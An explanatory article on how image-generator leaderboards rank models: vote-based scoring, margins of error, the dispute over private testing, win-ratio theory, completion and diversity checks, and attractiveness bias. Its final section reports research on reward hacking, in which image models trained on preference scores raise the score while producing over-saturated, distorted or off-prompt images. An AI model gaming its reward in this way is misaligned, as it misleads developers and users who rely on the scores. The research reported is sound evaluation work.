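A stable overall order doesn't guarantee that adjacent generators are ranked correctly, and the generators' confidence intervals partly overlapped. Xu and colleagues describe two contests between generators as consistent. In one, DiT won 42 comparisons, tied 44 and lost 16 against StyleGAN-XL, a win ratio of 0.63, which is significant even after correcting for the 28 possible pairs of generators. In the other, SiT-SDE won 27, tied 38 and lost 18 against SoFlow, a ratio of 0.55. The p-value for this result is about 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

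### How image arenas work

On Arena's image board, as in its chatbot contests, visitors write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. The models' names appear after the vote, and only votes cast before then count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Music Arena* (2025), which brought the format to music, says the format is appealing because all models are judged through the same procedure by the same crowd, and because visitors have their own reasons to use the site, which makes it easy to collect many votes.

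Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be publicly available, with an exception for announced releases, and have at least 1,000 votes. At least one of the two models in each contest must be public. Arena picks most public models about equally often, then reweights the votes so that differences in how often pairs are matched don't bias the scores. In the three-model cycle above, giving every pair equal weight would turn A's false lead back into a three-way tie, but the scores still wouldn't show the cycle.

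With 1,000 votes, a score's margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* copied Arena's text-to-image table in February 2026. GPT Image 1.5 was first with 1248 points, followed by two entries for Gemini 3 Pro Image with 1237 and 1233, each with a margin of error of 5 points. GPT Image 1.5's 11-point lead over the higher Gemini entry predicts a win ratio of 0.516. The 4-point gap between the two Gemini entries predicts 0.506, and detecting that difference from 0.5 with 90% power would take about 79,000 direct comparisons.

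Arena also cleans its vote data, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It has removed votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns since September 2025, and duplicate votes from the image boards since January 2026. In May 2026 it reported that people voting during ordinary chats favored the answer on the left. It corrected for this on four boards, none of which ranks image generators.

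Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs its leaderboard differently. The public voted at launch, and the first scores came from more than 45,000 preferences, according to Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena*. The votes now come from private evaluators screened by the company, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. They judge images made from the company's prompts and see short hints about what to look for.

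| | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Visitors write their own | Company writes them in English and refreshes them monthly |
| Mix of prompts | Whatever visitors submit, minus unsuitable prompts | Even across ten uses and nine abilities |
| Judges | Any visitor | Screened private evaluators |
| Scores | Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry, with FLUX.2 [dev] fixed at 1,000 points |

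Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its confidence intervals treat every vote as independent and may be "slightly narrow". They could be much too narrow, because each model makes only one image per prompt and votes on the same pair of images are correlated. If each pair received ten votes with a correlation of 0.4, the intervals should be about twice as wide. The company doesn't state how many people vote on each pair.

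The company also retires prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This saves votes but makes the gaps between models larger than they would be on unselected prompts. A useful column gives the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which discourages readers from taking a single rank too literally.

Alibaba has its own leaderboard, AI Arena. Everypixel Journal's *Qwen Image 2.0* describes it as a blind test in which people vote, and reports that Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 came first. Because Alibaba has an interest in how its own model ranks, that result needs support from an independent leaderboard before readers rely on it.

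### Why one model can have two ranks

The mix of prompts is probably the most important reason. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall on Arena but sixth for portraits, as Arena reported when it introduced its prompt categories. GPT Image 1.5 generally led overall, but Nano Banana Pro did better on 3D images. About 43% of Arena's image prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. On Artificial Analysis, interface design and architecture each count as much as consumer images, so a model that is best at photographs has less of an advantage there.

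The judges also have different information. Arena's visitors know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, while paid evaluators have to work it out from the text and the hints. A visitor who had a particular scene in mind may reject a beautiful image that an evaluator would choose.

Even the images may not be comparable between leaderboards. Artificial Analysis shows every image at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and shrinks larger ones to fit. Arena has listed a 2K version of Gemini 3 Pro Image separately from the ordinary one, but Artificial Analysis would remove the 2K version's resolution advantage. The company hosting a model can also affect its score. In August 2026, Arena changed the scores of the image model Cosmos3-Super to reflect the model's native service instead of an outside host.

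A model can rank third on one board and eighth on another, and both ranks can be correct because the boards use different prompts. For someone choosing a model, the more useful board is the one whose prompts most resemble their own. Averaging the two ranks would reflect an arbitrary mix of prompts.

### Does private testing give some developers an advantage?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that Arena's rules favored a few developers. A developer could privately test many unreleased versions of a chatbot, then release the one with the best score. The critics worried that this inflates the published score and mainly helps large companies.

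Part of the inflation is luck. Suppose a developer enters 50 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes. Each score then has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 50 will typically be about 14 points too high. In its reply, Arena gave a similar estimate for this case, about 11 points, and said the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It does fade, but if the site pools old and new votes, half of it remains after another 3,000 votes.

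The critics' simulation gave a boost of more than 100 points, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. For the best of 50 versions to gain 100 points, the spread would have to be about 44 points, or seven times what luck produces with 3,000 votes. A spread that large would have to come from real differences between the versions. Choosing the best would then give the developer a model that voters prefer, which Arena regards as a benefit of testing. New votes remove the luck but not a real improvement, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

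Arena has the better case on the size of the luck, but 11 points isn't negligible. That was the gap between first and second place on the image board in February 2026. The critics also submitted the same model more than once and got scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still gain 15 points.

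Arena also said that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for the smaller company Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The opportunity is still not quite equal, because a developer needs money to build extra versions. Arena acknowledged that larger laboratories naturally submit more.

A developer can also enter a version designed to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to people. Arena added the publicly downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules. More votes on the experimental version would have given a more precise measure of its popularity, but they wouldn't have helped people who could only download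 the other version.

### What has changed since

Arena now labels some scores "preliminary". In its reply to the critics, it had promised that models tested alongside more than ten others would carry a label until 2,000 new votes came in. The rule it introduced in September 2025 is broader, since it applies to every model tested anonymously before release, but also vaguer, since the label stays until there are "enough" new votes.

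The rules now deal with the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that wants an early place on the board must confirm in writing that the test version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for their public models, but the current rules don't mention that option. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from contests.

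Access to data is harder to compare. Under LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, developers could get a sample of up to 20% of the votes from a private test. Under the current rules, Arena shares conversation data from such tests to help developers improve their models, with no stated limit. Arena also sells evaluations to model developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

Developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results in private and withdraw any of them, which is the practice at the center of the complaint. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of versions tested and don't require anyone to publish it. Calculating each public score only from votes cast after the release would remove the benefit of lucky early votes. Publishing the number of versions would let readers see how much selection went into an entry. Until these changes are made,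 a preliminary lead of 10 or 15 points is too small to settle which model voters prefer.

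## Is the preferred model the better model?

A model that wins most of its comparisons is better in the sense that the chosen judges pick its output more often than the opponent's on the chosen prompts. For many purposes that is what matters, and there is a mathematical argument that preference data can't support any other kind of measure. But a slightly better model and one that often fails badly can have the same win ratio, and judges sometimes vote based on features that have little to do with the question.

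### The case for the win ratio

When people judge images for beauty or overall appeal, their votes directly measure what the developer wants to know. Votes can also reflect faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist, such as an eerie smile or a shadow that falls the wrong way.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make the mathematical argument in *Preference learning made easy*. They asked which measures of a generative model make sense if the only evidence is preference data. Such data comes from a distribution of prompts, two generators that each respond to the prompt, and a process that decides which output gets the vote. Researchers choose the prompts and the generators, but the voting process depends on who the judges are and how the researchers collect their votes. The paper is about language models, but the argument applies equally to images.

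Zhang and Ranganath require a measure to meet two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt and each model always gives the same output. The measure must then rise whenever people become more likely to prefer the model's output. Without this condition, a model could score well by producing the output that people like less.

The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires each simple case to count toward the overall score in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model produces one image 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the first image's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same rule applies to the mix of prompts and to the opponent's outputs.

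The proof follows quickly. A model that varies its output is a mixture of models that don't, so the second condition breaks every comparison down into simple cases. The first condition then gives each simple case a score that depends only on p, the probability that people prefer the model's output. The result is

score = average of h(p) over prompts, the model's outputs and the opponent's outputs

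where h is any function that always rises with p. If h(p) is just p, the score is the ordinary win ratio. Suppose people prefer the first image above to the opponent's image 80% of the time, and the second image 20% of the time. The model's win ratio is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62.

Every other measure violates one of the conditions. For example, some developers check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in each pair from a stored dataset. This violates the second condition, because the model may almost never produce the answers in that dataset.

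### What the proof leaves open

The proof allows measures other than the ordinary win ratio, because h can take many forms. With three judges per pair, for example, a model wins the majority with probability 3p² − 2p³, which rises with p. Counting majorities therefore meets both conditions, as counting votes does, although the two methods can produce different winners. The ordinary ratio has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it from one vote per pair, while any nonlinear h requires several votes on the same pair.

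The proof gives no guidance on choosing the opponent, the prompts or the judges, although each choice can change the result.

The claim is also limited to what Zhang and Ranganath say researchers can conclude "based on preference data alone". Someone who also knows which images contain errors has no reason to ignore that knowledge. Prevalence-consistency is a substantial assumption too, because it makes a model's score the average of its individual outputs' scores, so variety among the outputs does not raise the score.

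### Narrow wins and bad failures

Suppose model A's image is slightly better than its opponent's on 60% of prompts and unusable on the other 40%. If judges always pick the better image, A's win ratio is 0.60. Now suppose a user scores the images out of 100, giving A 72 against 70 on the first group and 20 against 70 on the second. A's average is about 51 and its opponent's is 70, so the opponent is the better choice for anyone who needs dependable results.

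Thurstone's method suggests a reply, because it estimates the size of a difference from the share of votes. If A wins 60% of comparisons narrowly, with 60% of the votes in each, and fails in the other 40%, with 5% of the votes in each, averaging the votes gives it a win ratio of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.38, and A loses. Counting only the majority vote of a large group of judges would still give A about 0.60, which is another reason to average votes.

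A win ratio reflects the size of a difference only when small differences are hard to see. Every judge may notice that one image is slightly sharper and choose it, even if none of them cares much. A serious error, such as a wrong date on a concert poster, can be easy to miss. Once a model's images lose nearly every vote, making them worse hardly changes the ratio. Researchers who want to measure the size of a difference can let judges answer "slightly better" or "much better", and can count unusable images separately.

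### A winner can still fail the task

If two editing models both set a clock to the wrong time, one can still win the comparison by drawing a nicer clock. In *DuplexBridge*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having people check whether each edit was complete, as well as compare edits side by side.

DuplexBridge is a method for training image editors to write a detailed specification of an edit and then carry it out. In one example, the model must make an analog clock show the time on a digital clock plus 90 minutes. If the digital clock reads 14:35, the specification should say 4:05. The edit can fail because the specification is wrong or because the model draws something else. During training, each of the two steps gets feedback on its own work. It also gets a reward for the final edit, but only if the other step has passed a check, which the researchers call a "gate". The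 gates are meant to keep one step's mistakes from affecting what the other learns.

The human study covered 200 tasks and counted an edit as complete only if it made every requested change and preserved everything it was supposed to. On the 194 tasks where people could reach a verdict on both results, a version of the system trained without gates completed 69.07%, while the full system completed 75.77%, or 13 more tasks. The 95% interval for this gain is wide, from 1.0 to 12.4 percentage points.

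The gain over the original editor, which worked directly from the user's instruction, was much larger, at 20.5 to 24.5 points depending on how unclear cases are counted. But that gain also reflects the written specifications and all the additional training, so it can't show what the gates contributed.

The side-by-side comparisons covered three criteria. The paper gives net preferences, which convert to these win ratios:

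| Opponent of the full system | Criterion | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version without gates | Following the instruction | 65 | 102 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Version without gates | Preserving the rest | 38 | 122 | 37 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.55 |
| Version without gates | Visual quality | 44 | 105 | 48 | 0.49 | 0.44–0.54 |
| Original editor | Following the instruction | 89 | 83 | 25 | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
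| Original editor | Preserving the rest | 70 | 94 | 33 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Original editor | Visual quality | 61 | 87 | 48 | 0.53 | 0.48–0.58 |

The gates would have seemed useless if Liu and colleagues had asked only about visual quality. They also reported that about a quarter of the winner's edits were still incomplete, which readers couldn't have learned from the 0.59 for following the instruction.

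The completion rate also misses partial improvements, because it counts an edit with one small error the same as an edit that did nothing. Against the version without gates, the full system had 35 more wins than losses in side-by-side votes on following the instruction, but completed only 13 more tasks. If judges always preferred a complete edit to an incomplete one, about 22 of that margin of 35 came from tasks on which both edits were complete or both were incomplete, where the completion rate shows no difference.

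Having people check whether each edit was complete also mattered. For the version without gates, the team's software passed a sixth of the edits that people judged incomplete.

Checking changes and preservation separately also showed a drawback of the gates. On the 180 hardest tasks in the full benchmark, each with nine requirements, adding gates lowered the share of edits with every requested change from 73% to 61%, according to the software, and raised the share that preserved everything from 49% to 53%. An overall preference for the full system would have hidden this tradeoff.

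### Slight agreement or a deep split?

A win ratio of 0.60 can mean that every judge picks model A 60% of the time, or that 60% of judges always pick A and the other 40% never do. In the first case, A is a slightly better choice for everyone. In the second, switching everyone to A would give 40% of people the style they dislike every time, and offering both models would be much better. The proof above can't distinguish these cases because p combines all the judges' preferences into one probability.

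Stable differences in taste seem to be common. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), 129 people rated pictures of art, fashion and landscapes. Agreement between them was only 0.19 to 0.24, where 1 would be perfect, but individuals gave similar scores when they saw the same picture again. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably taste rather than carelessness, though some of it may reflect how generously each person used the rating scale. In a user study for *PreferThinker* (2025), people named the main elements of their visual preferences as color, art style, medium, saturation and detail, most of which have no correct setting.

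The image company Krea argues that developers should stop averaging such tastes. In a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), it accepts that large and varied data helps with anatomy or legible text, where there is a right answer. But it says that tuning a model on everyone's aesthetic preferences produces a compromise that appeals to nobody.

Krea's own model has a deliberately distinctive style. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement of its public release, the model matched the commercial FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. A distinctive style therefore doesn't have to lower a model's preference score, although this is one example from a company promoting the model.

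Researchers can tell the two cases apart by calculating a win ratio for each judge. Suppose each judge votes on 20 pairs. If every judge has the same 60% chance of picking A, nearly all the ratios will fall between about 0.4 and 0.8. If some judges almost always pick A and the others almost always pick B, the ratios will cluster near 1 and 0. A chart of the ratios would make the difference easy to see and requires no extra votes.

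### One image at a time can't show variety

Someone looking for ideas usually generates several images and keeps the best. Suppose model A always produces the same image, which a user would score 60 out of 100. Model B's images score 50 on 60% of attempts and 70 on the other 40%. A's win ratio is 0.60, but if the user generates four images with each model, at least one of B's will be better than all of A's 87% of the time.

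Judges can assess variety if they see sets of images, but the question has to be specific. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) first tested several versions of the question on sets with known answers. When they didn't tell expert judges what was supposed to vary, the judges were right 30% of the time with four images per set and 27% with eight. That is about as good as guessing among the three possible answers: the first set is more diverse, the second is, or they are equally diverse.

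Naming the attribute, such as the material of a chair, raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. When the researchers also asked judges to count the different versions of the attribute in each set before comparing the sets, accuracy on sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

The main study compared five image generators on 86 combinations of a subject and an attribute, such as apples and their color. Each model made 20 images per prompt, and the researchers randomly combined these into ten sets of eight. Five people judged each comparison, and the researchers collected 24,591 judgments in total, including those from the pilots. No model was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, while Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 weren't significantly more diverse than any of the others.

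The judges in Albuquerque and colleagues' study agreed far more than those who compared single images in the Gecko study, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of models. Counting colors leaves less room for personal taste than choosing the better picture.

This was still a side-by-side comparison in which the models competed for wins, so this format can measure variety if raters see more than one image per model. Even with sets of images, the result covers only the attribute in the question. For example, a model could win on variety of color by drawing apples in every color, even if it put all of them on the same wooden table.

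### Features that attract votes

For images, the clearest measured example is the attractiveness of faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

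Of the two real photographs, participants tended to rank higher the one whose face they found more attractive, even when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetics, where attractiveness is a reasonable thing to consider. It is a less reasonable basis for judging fidelity, although part of the link between the two may be legitimate, since good lighting can improve both a face and a photograph.

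The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They matched the more attractive AI faces (average attractiveness rating 68 out of 100) against the less attractive real ones (34). The AI faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to a win ratio of 0.67. When the real faces were more attractive, by 64 to 54, they led by only about 12 points. Mannering and colleagues chose the faces to create these gaps, so the 124-point lead shows how much a large difference in attractiveness can matter but doesn't measure the error in today's leaderboards. Most leaderboards also include many prompts unrelated to faces.

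Direct evidence that vivid colors win votes is weaker. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) compared people's quality ratings with simple image features in six datasets. Ratings generally rose with sharpness, but the patterns for saturation and contrast were weaker or differed between datasets. People rated each image on its own, and a bright picture may have more of an advantage when shown next to a dull one. Liang and colleagues warn that a strong style can win judges over at first glance, but they don't measure the effect.

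Length and formatting are the features most often suspected of swaying votes on text answers. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, recalculated its ranking to adjust for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold type and lists. This changed the order of the models. On hard prompts, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that a longer answer may also be a better one, so the change doesn't prove that formatting misled voters. When a chatbot works through a problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is more likely to be right, so adjusting for length can remove some real differences in quality from the ranking.

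### Training a model to win votes

Small biases matter more when developers train a model to win. They usually first train scoring software to predict people's votes, then train an image model to score highly. The image model learns whatever raises the score, including how to exploit the software's mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the images don't improve as intended.

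*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro on HPS, a popular preference score. The score rose, but the images became over-saturated, with distorted objects and duplicated limbs, and measures of composition and prompt-following fell. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a related score, HPSv2, kept rising after image quality collapsed around step 160 of training, again with severe over-saturation. Training on choices between pairs of images was more stable.

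Human taste alone doesn't explain these failures, because HPS also missed flaws that people could see. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one image clean and the other visibly flawed. HPS gave the clean image a higher score in only 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than guessing. Still, on a separate benchmark, the model trained on HPS scored higher than the original for consistency with the prompt (0.30 against 0.24) and for realism (0.45 against 0.36).

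Preference scores can even rise when images contradict the prompt. Mannering's team used HPSv2.1 to steer the image model PixArt-α on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Software rated the attractiveness of the faces on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The preference score rose too, although the images now showed the opposite of what the prompt requested. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives a similar example with HPSv3, in which the image looked polished but broke specific requirements in the prompt.

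Training on much more data didn't solve the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues, most of whom work at Arena, trained scoring software on about 5 million of the site's votes and used it to train two strong image models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They also tried adding checklists, which rewarded images for including what the prompt asked for and, when the prompt called for strict adherence, for leaving out everything else. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged each trained model against its original version.

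| Training signal | FLUX.2-dev | Ideogram-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 0.507 | 0.266 |
| Preference score and checklists | 0.642 | 0.553 |

Training on the preference score alone made Ideogram-4 much worse and left FLUX.2-dev about level with its original version. Checklists alone weren't enough either. Rewarding FLUX.2-dev only for including the requested content gave it a ratio of just 0.366. Even with both signals, the model still added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when a prompt asked for a storybook illustration.

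Ban and colleagues made further changes to reduce these habits and entered the final version of FLUX.2-dev on Arena. It scored 1,202 points from human votes, against 1,133 for the original model, a lead that is well outside the margins of error and corresponds to a win ratio of about 0.60. Arena's visitors therefore favored a model whose training had included explicit checks on the prompt, even though the researchers report that software trained on visitors' votes largely missed such details. The team didn't enter the versions trained only on the preference score, so nobody knows whether human voters would have rejected them as the model judge did. For a model trained on predicted votes, a high predicted score is weak evidence of quality, and new human votes are a much better test.
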